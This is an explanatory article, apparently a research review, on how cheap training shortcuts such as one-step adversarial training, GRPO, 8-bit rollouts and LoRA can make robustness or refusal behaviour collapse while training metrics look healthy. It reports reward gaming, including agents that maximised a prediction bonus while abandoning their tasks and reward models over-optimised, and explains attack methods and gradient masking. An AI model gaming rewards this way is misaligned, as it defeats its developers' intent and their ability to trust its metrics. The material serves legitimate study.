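# Sudden collapse of safety-relevant properties under cheap training

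## What is being trained, what is saved, and what counts as a collapse

Developers train AI models to do tasks and also to have traits that prevent harm. An image classifier can learn to resist pictures that someone has altered to fool it. A chatbot can learn to refuse requests for help with a crime, or to answer in the way people prefer. This training takes a lot of computation, so developers use cheaper substitutes, such as a weaker attack, an automatic judge instead of human ones, or arithmetic with fewer digits. These substitutes often work, but in some documented cases the trait formed normally, held for thousands of training steps, and then vanished within about a hundred, while the metrics the developer was monitoring changed little.

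### How a training run works

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. Large language models have billions of them. The network turns an input into an output, and a second formula, the loss, measures the gap between that output and the desired one as a single number, where lower is better. The gradient gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. The training program moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and a setting called the learning rate controls how far.

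Each such move is called a step. The program computes it from a batch, a small random selection of the training examples. *Fast is Better than Free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) used batches of 128 images from CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, so one complete pass through them, called an epoch, takes 391 steps. From time to time the program saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, that the developer can return to.

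A seed is the number that starts the random-number generator, which determines things like the initial weights and the order of the batches. Training with the same settings and a different seed is the closest this field comes to repeating an experiment, and the results can differ greatly. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) trained image classifiers with one fast method from four seeds, and two of the four lost their resistance to attack. A single run that stays resistant is therefore weak evidence that the method reliably avoids collapse.

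Chatbot training often ends with reinforcement learning, in which there is no single correct output to compare the model's answers with. The model in training, now called the policy, generates answers. Each answer receives a score, called the reward, and the training step makes high-scoring answers more probable. *Jet-RL* (Xi, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard arrangement of four networks: the policy, a reference model that is often a copy of the policy from the start of training, a reward model that supplies the scores, and a critic that predicts them. To keep the policy from moving too far from the reference model, the program computes the KL divergence between them, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. In each step, the policy generates answers, the other networks evaluate them, and the trainer updates the weights.

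### Why the training numbers and the property can part ways

A protective property is a trained trait meant to prevent harm, such as resistance to altered inputs or refusal of harmful requests. A training signal is any quantity that the training run already computes, such as loss, reward, gradient size or answer length. A reference test is a stronger measurement of the property itself that takes more resources to run and is not part of the training objective.

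Adversarial training, the standard way of making a classifier resistant, shows the distinction exactly. Wong and colleagues state the goal as

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_i \max_{\delta \in \Delta} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i + \delta),\, y_i\big)$$

Here θ stands for the weights, x for a picture, y for its correct label, ℓ for the loss and δ for an alteration of the pixels. The set Δ contains the permitted alterations, typically those that change no colour value by more than 8/255 of its range. The inner part finds the worst permitted alteration, and the outer part adjusts the weights to withstand it. Finding the true worst case is infeasible for networks of useful size, so training uses an attack that approximates it with little compute, and the training loss is the loss under that attack. A reference test runs a stronger attack. The training loss and the test result agree as long as the training attack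 keeps finding alterations close to the worst case. If the network changes so that the training attack no longer finds them, the loss can be low even though the network has no defence against the stronger attack.

An average loss can also hide damage to specific facts. In *Linger and Lose*, Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026) trained small language models on invented biographies, which let them measure in bits how much knowledge each model had stored. They restricted most of the weights to three possible values, an extreme way to save memory. A model with 25 million weights then stored only 9% as much knowledge as an identically trained full-precision model, but its perplexity, the usual loss-based measure, was only 1.58 times as high. In the checkpoints they examined, the damage was almost entirely to one item, the month of birth, and averaging over the whole text makes that kind of damage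 harder to see.

Training improves the signal it optimizes, and it improves the property only where the two move together. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) gave language-model agents doing simulated household tasks a small extra reward for predicting their next observation. By the end of the affected runs, the agents predicted almost perfectly but completed almost no tasks.

A reference test can fail too. At the end of training, one of Pan's classifiers still correctly classified 59% of the held-out validation images under a ten-step attack, but only about 26% of fresh test images under a fifty-step attack. Anyone relying on the validation score, which was meant for choosing the best checkpoint, would have overestimated this classifier's robustness.

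### What each saving replaces

Using one attack step instead of many makes adversarial training faster. The one-step attack, FGSM (fast gradient sign method), computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and shifts every pixel by a fixed amount in whichever direction raises the loss. The multi-step attack, PGD (projected gradient descent), repeats this with smaller shifts and pulls the result back into the permitted range after each one; PGD-10 takes ten steps. Wong and colleagues estimate that training against an N-step attack is typically N times slower than ordinary training, whereas an epoch with the one-step attack takes about as long as two ordinary epochs. With the same general speed-ups applied to both methods, they reached 45% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 in 6.3 minutes with one step and 17.5 minutes with seven.

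Human raters cannot score every answer that a policy writes during preference training. Developers instead collect a limited number of human comparisons between answers to the same question, train a reward model on them, and use it to score the policy's answers. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning in language models, describes the usual precaution, a penalty on the policy's KL divergence from the reference model. The penalty is meant to limit over-optimisation, in which the reward model's scores keep rising while the true quality of the answers falls.

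The same paper introduced a way to do without the critic, which is typically about as large as the policy and correspondingly expensive. A critic answers the question of whether a given answer scored better than expected. Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, gets this from a comparison instead. The policy writes several answers to one question (64 in the paper's main experiment), and each answer's advantage is

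$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where r is the list of rewards in the group. A positive advantage makes an answer more probable and a negative one makes it less so. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes the same method in the training of a large general-purpose model. The division by the standard deviation is easy to overlook. When the rewards in a group lie close together, it blows tiny differences up to full size.

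Generating the answers is the slowest part of reinforcement learning. Xi and colleagues found that it took over 70% of training time once answers could run past 8,000 tokens (word fragments). Developers therefore generate answers with a fast program separate from the trainer, and some run it with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which ideally doubles its speed. *FP8-RL* (Qiu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports throughput gains of up to 44% from this method, with accuracy close to that of the 16-bit runs, provided that the trainer reweighted each token to correct for the difference between the two programs. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains that some difference, called the training-inference mismatch, exists even without 8-bit numbers. The two programs load identical weights but run different code and add numbers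 in different orders, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token.

The last way to reduce the memory and computation needed for training is to update fewer weights. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes each large weight matrix W and trains a small addition to it, called an adapter, which is the product of two thin matrices B and A. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows and thin matrices of width 16 (the adapter's "rank"), the adapter has 131,072 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. LoRA reduces computation less than memory because every pass still uses the frozen weights. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, estimates that LoRA needs slightly more than two-thirds of the computation of full training. The article found that LoRA matched full training on datasets of the size common in late-stage training,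 but did worse once the data exceeded the adapter's capacity.

Training a small adapter can also give a model a protective property. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) trained three reasoning models of 7 to 14 billion weights to refuse harmful requests. Adapters of rank 1, the smallest possible, made the models about as safe as full training did and reduced their reasoning ability less.

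### When a fall counts as a collapse

In a hypothetical run, a developer trains a chatbot for 2,000 steps on harmful requests paired with refusals. The training signal is the loss on those pairs. At intervals, the developer scores the chatbot on a reference test of 500 harmful requests that people have written in their own words.

| Step | Training loss | Refusals on the reference test |
|---|---|---|
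| 0 | 1.90 | 12% |
| 400 | 1.10 | 61% |
| 800 | 0.82 | 84% |
| 1,200 | 0.71 | 88% |
| 1,300 | 0.69 | 86% |
| 1,400 | 0.66 | 31% |
| 2,000 | 0.60 | 26% |

The loss improves at every reading, but the refusal rate falls by 55 percentage points between steps 1,300 and 1,400, perhaps because the training requests all shared the same phrasing and the model learned to respond to that phrasing instead of to the harm in the request. A developer who tested only at the end would find a refusal rate of 26% and might conclude that the training had never worked. A developer who had kept the checkpoint from step 1,300 could go back to it.

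A collapse is a large, rapid fall in the reference test score. As a rule of thumb, the score must fall by at least half of its earlier peak within a twentieth of the run or less, with no lasting recovery at the next few measurements. The invented run only just meets these criteria.

Published definitions vary in strictness. Wong and colleagues coined the term catastrophic overfitting for when a classifier suddenly loses its robustness to multi-step attacks while still resisting the one-step attack it trained on. *SORA* (2026), a later paper on fast adversarial training, describes robustness dropping to 0% within "a few epochs". Pan gives a rule that can be applied to a training log. Accuracy under PGD-10 must drop by more than 30 percentage points in one epoch and stay below 10% for the next three, while accuracy under the one-step attack remains above 30%. The rule specifies both the size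 and the speed of the fall, but a classifier whose robustness never passed 30% could not meet it, which is a reason to measure the fall as a share of the peak. Paudel and Sheshappanavar require stored knowledge to exceed 0.25 bits per weight and then measure below 0.2 at two evaluations in a row. They set no limit on speed, so a slow decline below the threshold would also count, although the falls they recorded were mostly abrupt.

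How sudden a fall looks also depends on how often someone measures it. Measured once per epoch, Pan's plain one-step run fell from 45% to 0.5% between consecutive readings. Measured every 25 batches, the drop took 75 batches, which is about a fifth of an epoch and 0.2% of the run if each batch held 128 images.

Paudel and Sheshappanavar distinguish collapse from slow decay, which they call erosion. The distinction matters in practice because erosion can turn into collapse. They held two models, trained from different seeds, at a fixed learning rate of 0.00012, and both eroded for about 250 passes through the data before collapsing.

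A run that visibly breaks is an easier problem. The loss spikes, the gradient explodes, and the developer stops the run and restarts from a checkpoint. The property may well collapse at the same moment, but the developer can see that something is wrong without a reference test. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports two patterns on mathematics problems. Under one algorithm, the reward fell together with clear anomalies in loss and gradient. In one set-up of another algorithm, the reward fell to roughly 0.4 without a loss spike of comparable size.

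*Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) uses "collapse" in another sense, to mean that every answer in a group has received the same reward. All the advantages are then zero, so the policy learns nothing from that group. Learning stalls, but no property has necessarily declined.

Jumps between model sizes need the most care to interpret. A chart of finished models can show an ability appearing or disappearing at some size, but each point comes from a separate run. Only measurements taken during a run can show whether a model without the ability never learned it or learned it and then lost it. In the biography experiments, the three-valued models retained 36% of full-precision knowledge at 2.5 million weights and 6% at 50 million. Measurements during training showed that the models at the two largest sizes had learned a good part of the facts and then lost most of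 them. The final checkpoints alone would have suggested that larger models of this type never learn the facts.

### Direct evidence and evidence by analogy

The work on adversarial attacks measures how well image classifiers resist altered inputs, which is a protective property. Studies that track whether language models refuse harmful requests or show other aligned behaviour also measure protective properties. Work on reward models does too when the reference test is human judgement of the answers or a careful substitute for it.

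Other evidence applies to protective properties only by analogy, because the studies measured other things. Wang's agents did household and shopping tasks. The experiments on mismatched generators mostly tested mathematics, and Paudel and Sheshappanavar measured memory of invented people. Research on grokking, a rapid rise in test accuracy long after a network has fitted its training data, relies heavily on toy arithmetic.

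Some of these analogies are better than others. Faults in the training algorithm or its implementation, such as the division inside GRPO or the gap between generator and trainer, do not depend on what the reward measures, so they apply to a reward for harmless answers as much as to one for correct sums. The biography collapse is a weaker guide because it occurred only when the data contained an item that the model could never learn to predict, and refusal training has no obvious counterpart to that. Refusal may also be represented differently in a network than mathematical skill is. A rank-1 adapter is enough to instil it, which suggests that it depends on very few directions among the weights. This could make refusal easier to disrupt than the ability to do algebra, or more likely to be left unchanged by training.

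## Catastrophic overfitting: robustness lost within one epoch

The best-documented collapse of a protective property occurs in image classifiers trained to resist adversarial examples. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) describes an adversarial example as an input that the classifier originally got right but gets wrong after a change people cannot notice. Classifiers misclassify adversarial examples far more often than images with random noise, even when the noise is much larger than the adversarial change.

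Adversarial training, the min-max problem of the previous section, means training on such pictures. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that if the loss is small even for the worst permitted alteration, no permitted alteration can fool the network. Training that relies on a weak attack loses this guarantee.

### The two attacks and their cost

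The one-step attack, FGSM, computes

$$\delta = \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, \ell(f_\theta(x), y)\big)$$

The symbol ∇ₓ stands for the gradient with respect to the picture x. The sign function keeps only whether the gradient is positive or negative for each colour value, and the radius ε sets the size of the change. With ε at 8/255, every colour value moves by 8 levels on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

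The multi-step attack, PGD, repeats a smaller version of this step:

$$\delta_{t+1} = \text{clip}\big(\delta_t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x\, \ell(f_\theta(x + \delta_t), y)),\; -\epsilon,\; \epsilon\big)$$

Each step has size α, and the clip function cuts any change larger than ε back to ε. PGD recomputes the gradient at the altered picture after every step, so it can follow a curved loss, whereas FGSM uses only the gradient at the starting point.

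Each gradient requires one forward and one backward pass through the network. One-step training needs two gradients per batch, one for the attack and one for the weights, while N-step training needs N + 1. Seven-step training should therefore take four times as long as one-step training. Wong and colleagues measured a ratio of 4.2, with epochs of 105 seconds for seven steps and 25 seconds for one. Their reference test required far more computation because it ran 50 steps from each of 10 random starting points, or 500 gradients per image.

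PGD is a reasonable reference test because further searching seldom finds a more harmful alteration. Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures, and the final losses for each picture were close together, with no outliers. A rare, much more harmful alteration could still exist, but an attack that uses only gradients is unlikely to find it.

### How one-step training came back

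Early evidence was against one-step training. Kurakin and colleagues used a one-step attack to train a large classifier on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs. At a radius of 8 levels, the classifier labeled 74.5% of pictures correctly under that attack, compared with 27.2% for a network with ordinary training. Under an iterative version of the attack, the figures were 3.0% and 1.8%, so one-step training had added almost no protection against it.

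Networks trained on FGSM images could be more accurate on attacked images than on unaltered ones, an effect called label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the alteration, and the networks had learned to infer the label from the alteration. The effect disappeared when they were tested with an iterative attack, whose alterations are less predictable.

Mądry and colleagues also found that FGSM training at large radii gave no robustness to PGD. It worked better at small radii because the one-step attack found nearly the same perturbations as PGD. Researchers therefore treated multi-step training as the only reliable method for several years.

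Wong, Rice and Kolter changed this in 2020 with a small modification. Before taking the single step, they moved each colour value by a random amount within the permitted range. They then compared several variants on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, averaging over three seeds:

| Training attack | Step size | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Accuracy under the 50-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step from the unaltered picture | 8/255 | 85.2% | 0.0% |
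| One step from the previous batch's alteration | 8/255 | 86.0% | 42.4% |
| One step from a random start | 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% |
| One step from a random start | 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| One step from a random start | 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% |
| Seven steps | – | 82.5% | 50.7% |

The random start closed most of the gap to seven-step training, but the failure returned when the step was too long. Accuracy on unaltered pictures does not show which networks have failed, because the two that score zero under attack are among the most accurate in the table on those pictures.

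*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) had already used a random start, but over a smaller range and followed by a step half as long. When Wong and colleagues reran that method on handwritten digits with ten seeds, robust accuracy averaged 35% with a standard deviation of 36 points, evidently because some runs worked and others failed. Their version averaged 86%, with a standard deviation below one point.

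Wong and colleagues then examined the failed variants. Accuracy under PGD had risen to a reasonable level and then dropped to 0% within a couple of epochs, a collapse they named catastrophic overfitting. They suggested that unnoticed collapses may explain why earlier attempts at one-step training had failed. Kurakin and colleagues, for example, reported results against iterative attacks only from near the end of training, so their figures cannot show whether the network never acquired robustness to these attacks or acquired it and lost it.

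The random start made collapse rarer but did not eliminate it. In *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training*, Li, Jana and colleagues (2020) trained with the random start from 25 seeds. They planned to train for 100 epochs with a learning-rate schedule that suits multi-step training, but every run collapsed before epoch 70. Most of the 30-epoch runs by Wong and colleagues had ended before they could collapse.

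### The collapse, batch by batch

Pan measured the fall in robustness more than once per epoch, using FGSM without a random start, the variant most prone to collapse. He trained a ResNet-18, a common image classifier with 18 layers, on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of radius 8/255. The other settings came from *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026), which compares more than twenty fast methods under identical conditions. Each run had 100 epochs, and each epoch had 383 batches, with 49,000 training pictures in batches of 128.

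The collapse came between epochs 19 and 21 in all three seeds. Pan saved the weights every 100 batches, together with a running average of recent weights that the benchmark's procedure already maintains. The last healthy checkpoint and the next one compare as follows:

| Measurement | Last healthy checkpoint | 100 batches later |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered pictures | 73% | 80% |
| Accuracy under PGD-10 | 44% | 11% |
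| Agreement between the directions of the training attack and PGD-10 | 0.82 | 0.00 |

The last row gives the cosine between the directions of the training attack and the stronger attack, which is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are unrelated. In about a quarter of an epoch, the two went from roughly aligned to largely unrelated. Accuracy on unaltered pictures rose at the same time, so a developer who tracked only that measure would have thought training was going well. The averaged weights kept 44 to 46% accuracy under PGD-10 throughout, and one of the remedies makes use of this.

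The main fall in accuracy under attack took only 75 batches, but some pictures were lost before it began. Pan attacked the same 1,000 validation pictures at every checkpoint, from the same random starting points, and counted a picture as lost once the attack succeeded at three checkpoints in a row. Of the pictures that the network initially classified correctly under attack, 16% were lost at least 100 batches before the median picture.

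The order in which the network lost pictures was partly predictable from its state before the collapse. For each unaltered picture, Pan computed that earlier network's margin, which is its score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. The pictures lost early had a median margin of 1.02, compared with 1.62 for the rest, so the pictures that the network had only just classified correctly tended to go first. A second network, trained independently, lost the same pictures in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.48 (1 would mean an identical order), so the order depends to a fair degree on the pictures themselves.

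These details come from very few runs, and the measuring itself affects which runs collapse. Each extra test uses random numbers that training would otherwise have used, so adding tests effectively creates a different run, even with the same seed. The general pattern is better supported than the exact timing. In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021) saw plain FGSM training collapse at about epoch 13 on the same data and at the same radius. Their batches were twice as large, so this was after roughly 2,500 training steps, whereas Pan's runs lasted more than 7,000. They also produced a collapse with a different one-step attack, which suggests that the problem is not specific to FGSM.

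Some collapses are temporary. Li and colleagues tested two random-start runs every 10 batches over the last five epochs. One lost its robustness permanently. The other looked robust when measured once per epoch, but the more frequent tests showed its robustness dropping suddenly and recovering within a few batches. They concluded that the random start works mainly by helping the network recover. To test this, they removed the random start and ran a few batches of PGD training whenever robustness dropped. The network ended up robust despite several such drops.

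Pan's criterion for a collapse, introduced in the previous section, excludes these brief dips because it requires robustness to stay low for three further epochs. It also requires a minimum one-step accuracy, which excludes networks that have stopped working altogether. It uses only validation accuracy, which the benchmark's procedure records every epoch, so anyone with the log can apply it. But because it relies on validation accuracy, it misses Pan's classifier whose validation score stayed high after it had lost most of its robustness on test pictures.

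### Ordinary and robust overfitting

The name "catastrophic overfitting" is somewhat misleading. In ordinary overfitting, a network fits its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones. In catastrophic overfitting, accuracy on new unaltered pictures rises, but the network loses its robustness even on the pictures it trained on. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli describe this as overfitting to the weak attack used in training rather than to the training data. They define it, for any training attack, as a sudden rise in accuracy under that attack together with a sudden fall in accuracy under a stronger one, on both training and test pictures.

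Robust overfitting is a separate problem that also affects multi-step training. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with PGD for 200 epochs. Its test accuracy under PGD attack peaked at 56.8% shortly after epoch 100, when the learning rate was first cut, and then fell to 48.6% by the end of training. This drop is about a seventh of the peak, spread over nearly half the run, which is much too small and slow to count as a collapse.

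A strong attack on some training pictures can distinguish catastrophic overfitting from robust overfitting. After catastrophic overfitting, the network fails on these pictures too. In robust overfitting, accuracy on attacked training pictures keeps improving while accuracy on attacked test pictures declines. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (Wei, Guo and Wang, 2025) offers an explanation for robust overfitting. Early in training, the network relies partly on features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. It later drops them because wheels also raise the score for the wrong vehicle, which keeps the training loss from falling further. But shared features help with new pictures, since wheels at least rule out the animals.

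One-step training can suffer both a sudden collapse and a slower decline in robustness. Rice and colleagues' long runs with a random start and a step of 10/255 eventually collapsed. Shortening the step to 7/255 prevented this, but accuracy under PGD still fell from 46.3% to 40.2%.

### Gradient masking, the end state

A network masks its gradients when harmful alterations exist but the gradients no longer lead an attack to them. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* explains why one-step training permits this. A low loss under the one-step attack can mean either that the network has become robust, so that no permitted alteration does much harm, or that it has changed so that the one-step attack produces harmless alterations. One-step attacks on networks of the second type produced images that even undefended classifiers could easily classify, so these networks had made the attack itself less effective.

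*Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) shows the second outcome developing during a run. Early in single-step training, FGSM and PGD raised the loss by similar amounts. Later, PGD raised it much more, because the loss had come to curve sharply around each image and a single gradient no longer described it well. In networks trained with PGD, the gap between the two attacks stayed small throughout.

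Masking can also occur without collapse, since some defences produce it by design. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences accepted that year at a leading machine-learning conference and circumvented seven with attacks built to get around masked gradients. In catastrophic overfitting, the network is actually robust at first, and its gradients become masked during training.

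Masking also explains why ordinary accuracy rises. Once the training attack stops working, the network is in effect training on clean images, so it becomes more accurate on them and less robust to attacks.

Some multi-step attacks also fail against a masked network. Pan ran PGD-3, with three steps of 2/255 each, during the collapse. Robust accuracy rose to 86% under PGD-3 while it disappeared under PGD-10. Wong and colleagues had detected collapses with a five-step attack on a single training batch, so a few steps can determine whether a check is useful or misleading.

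A ten-step attack can also miss the collapse. One collapsed network in Pan's experiments classified 43% of validation images correctly under PGD-10, but only 7.5% under AutoAttack, a standard combination of several strong attacks. For comparison, the PGD-trained classifiers in Pan and Yao's benchmark scored 48% under PGD-10 and 44% under AutoAttack.

The benchmark appears to contain another case. ELLE, a fast method that penalises curvature in the loss, averaged 51% accuracy under PGD-10 over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 3 points. Under AutoAttack, the same networks averaged 32%, with a standard deviation of 25 points. Two scores near 47% and one near 3% would give that average and spread, so one of the three networks had probably collapsed without PGD-10 detecting it.

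## Why the one-step attack fails, and the remedies each explanation suggests

Gradient masking describes a classifier after catastrophic overfitting, but it does not explain how ordinary training steps produce that state. Researchers have offered several explanations, most with a remedy. A remedy's success is only weak evidence for the explanation behind it, because remedies with quite different rationales often reach similar robustness.

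### A step that overshoots the peak

Suppose an attacker can alter a picture in only one direction, by a distance t of up to 8 levels on the scale of 0 to 255, and the loss along that line is

$$L(t) = 0.4 + 0.8t - 0.1t^2$$

| Distance t | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.4 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Slope | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.8 |

FGSM uses only the slope at the unaltered picture. That slope is positive, so FGSM moves the full 8 levels. If the slope had stayed at 0.8, the loss there would be 6.8, but it has returned to 0.4. With two classes, the network answers wrongly whenever the loss exceeds 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), so this network is right at both ends of the line and wrong almost everywhere between them. A multi-step attack with steps of 2 levels recomputes the slope after each step and stops at 4, where the loss peaks.

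Training on the FGSM image cannot fix this, because the loss at t = 8 is already low and leaves the weight update little to correct. The objective never includes the peak at t = 4, which a step half as long would have reached. *ZeroGrad* (Golgooni, Saberi et al., 2021) describes an earlier remedy of this kind, which tries several fractions of the full step and trains on the smallest one that fools the network.

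A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, so a real attack can also fail by moving in a poor direction. Both failures happen because the gradient at the starting point is a bad predictor of the loss further away.

### Loss of local linearity

If the gradient were identical throughout the permitted range, one full step would find the worst alteration exactly. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, measured how nearly this holds with a quantity they call gradient alignment:

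$$\mathbb{E}\big[\cos\big(\nabla_x \ell(x),\; \nabla_x \ell(x+\eta)\big)\big]$$

Here η is a random alteration within the permitted range, and the average is over pictures and alterations. A value of 1 means the gradient points the same way everywhere nearby. In the one-dimensional example, the slope at a random point between 0 and 8 has the same sign as the starting slope half the time and the opposite sign the other half, so the average is 0.

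When a ResNet-18 variant was trained with plain FGSM at radius 8/255, gradient alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch, around epoch 23. Accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the average loss under PGD had never exceeded the loss under FGSM by more than 5%, so FGSM had been almost as strong an attack as PGD. An untrained network starts with an alignment of about 0.85, which helps explain why one-step training works at first.

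Andriushchenko and Flammarion then looked for the smallest network that would collapse. A network with a single convolutional layer of four filters was enough, at radius 10/255. A filter is a small grid of weights that the network slides across the picture. After the collapse, one of the four had become close to a Laplace filter, an edge detector that strongly amplifies fine-grained noise. Its outputs on an unaltered picture were mostly negative. The network sets negative outputs to zero, so most patches contributed nothing to the gradient through this filter. Slight random noise pushed nearly half of the outputs above zero, and the gradient then came largely from different patches. When they set this filter to zero, alignment rose from 0.08 to 0.71, about its value before the collapse. They could not find an equivalent filter in deep networks.

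The proposed remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the training loss that grows as gradient alignment falls. On CIFAR-10 it prevented collapse at every radius up to 16/255 over five seeds, and in further runs at 24/255 and 32/255. It also prevented collapse when training lasted 200 epochs. The penalty is a function of gradients, so lowering it requires computing the gradient of a gradient, which made training about three times slower than plain FGSM.

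The same paper gives a different account of why a random start helps. Wong and colleagues had suggested that it makes the training alterations more varied. To test this, Andriushchenko and Flammarion ran PGD training but pushed every colour value to the edge of its permitted range, which removes the variety. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for normal PGD training. They argue that the random start mainly makes the alteration smaller. For a step of size α from a random start, they proved that the average length of the alteration is at most

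$$\sqrt{d}\,\sqrt{-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon} + \frac{\alpha^2}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}}$$

where d is the number of colour values. Plain FGSM always produces a length of √d·ε. With the step that Wong and colleagues recommended, 1.25 times the radius, the bound is 0.89 times that length, equivalent to a plain FGSM step of about 7/255 instead of 8/255. A shorter alteration stays where a straight line approximates the loss better.

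They checked this by training with a plain step of 7/255 and no random start. Over five seeds, with training stopped before any collapse, robust accuracy was 45.4%, compared with 45.6% for the random start and 36.4% for the full plain step. The formula also fits the failure at a step of 16/255 in the comparison by Wong and colleagues. That step is twice the radius, so after clipping, every colour value ends up at the edge wherever it started, and the alteration is as long as in plain FGSM.

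Length cannot be the whole explanation. N-FGSM, a later method, draws its random noise from a range wider than the permitted one and omits the clipping. With noise of up to twice the radius and a step of one radius, its alterations are about 1.5 times as long as plain FGSM's. Yet N-FGSM avoids collapse, as Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022) point out in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*. A result on ImageNet is also hard to explain by length. At radius 6/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion's random-start run lost its robustness after three epochs while their plain FGSM run did not, the reverse of what they had seen on CIFAR-10. They lacked the resources to repeat these runs with other seeds.

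Golgooni and colleagues blame the sign function in the FGSM formula. It moves every colour value by the same amount, even those with a gradient close to zero. A small change in the weights can flip the sign of such a gradient, which abruptly changes the attack on the same picture. ZeroGrad does not change the colour values with the smallest gradients, 35% of them on CIFAR-10. The variant MultiGrad does not change those whose gradient sign differs between three random starts. Over two seeds, these methods reached 47.6% and 47.9% accuracy under a 50-step attack, compared with 47.6% for GradAlign and 50.0% for training with PGD-10. ZeroGrad adds almost no computation. The supporting evidence is that the weights jump sharply in the same epoch as the collapse, but this jump could as easily be a consequence of the collapse as its cause.

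Alignment and PGD accuracy fall in the same epoch, so the measurements describe how FGSM stops working. They don't explain why the network's loss becomes curved after staying nearly linear for twenty epochs.

### Features that make the loss bend

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tried to answer that question by causing collapses deliberately. They gave each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes its own coarse pattern of +1 and −1 values and added it to every picture of that class:

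$$\tilde{x} = x + \beta\, v(y)$$

Here v(y) is the pattern for class y and β is its strength. The pattern reveals the label, so it is very easy to learn. But an attacker who can change each colour value by up to ε can erase any pattern with β less than ε.

The experiments used FGSM training at radii of 4/255 and 6/255, where the original images cause no collapse. When the patterns added to the images were much weaker than the radius, the network did not use them and became as robust as usual. When they were much stronger, the network could classify using the patterns alone and was very robust. When their strength was about equal to the radius, robust accuracy dropped to zero.

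To find out what the networks had learned, the researchers set the strength to 8/255 and the radius to 6/255. They tested on pictures with the right patterns, with no patterns, and with the patterns of other classes. A network trained without attacks was almost perfect with the right patterns and useless without them. A PGD-trained network used both the patterns and the original content. The FGSM-trained network also used both until about epoch 8, when it collapsed and began using only the patterns.

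They also tracked curvature, which is how fast the gradient changes as the picture changes (formally, the largest eigenvalue of the loss's second-derivative matrix, averaged over 100 training pictures). Curvature rose steeply under both kinds of training in the early epochs. Under PGD it then levelled off, because a multi-step attack exploits a curved loss and training corrects for the curvature. Under FGSM it kept rising and ended about 100 times as high. Unmodified CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255 produced the same two-stage rise.

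On this account, curvature starts as a by-product of learning to be robust. The easy features alone do not withstand an attack, so the network has to combine them with harder ones, which makes it less linear. Once the loss is curved enough that FGSM fails, training no longer penalises dependence on the easy features, and the network goes back to relying on them. A control experiment supports the link between combining features and curvature. The researchers removed from each picture everything that overlapped with the patterns, so that the network had no need to combine the two. After this change, none of the previously tested combinations of strength and radius caused a collapse, and curvature stayed low.

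This explanation suggests changing the data. Removing fine detail from CIFAR-10 images raised the robust accuracy of plain FGSM training at radius 8/255 from 0.0% to 47.0%, close to the 49.7% that PGD training reached on the same images. At radius 16/255, however, FGSM training still scored 0.0%, compared with 28.4% for PGD training, so fine detail is at most one of the features involved.

This is the only explanation with an experiment that switches the collapse on and off by changing its supposed cause, and the effect also appeared on four other image datasets and in a larger network. The evidence is weaker for natural images. Nobody has identified the features in unmodified CIFAR-10 that act like the patterns, so the case there rests on the similar rise in curvature. The experiments also showed that reference tests using PGD can miss the collapse. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of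 ImageNet, some collapsed networks resisted both the one-step attack and PGD, and only AutoAttack exposed them.

### Overfitting to a single step length

FGSM always moves a picture by the same amount, so a network can lower its training loss by becoming accurate at that exact distance. *SORA* calls this epsilon overfitting. The paper tested a collapsed network, trained at 8/255, against FGSM steps of other lengths, including steps in the opposite direction. Accuracy was high at 6/255 and −2/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255 and −6/255. The loss therefore rises and falls even along the line that the training attack follows, as in the one-dimensional example.

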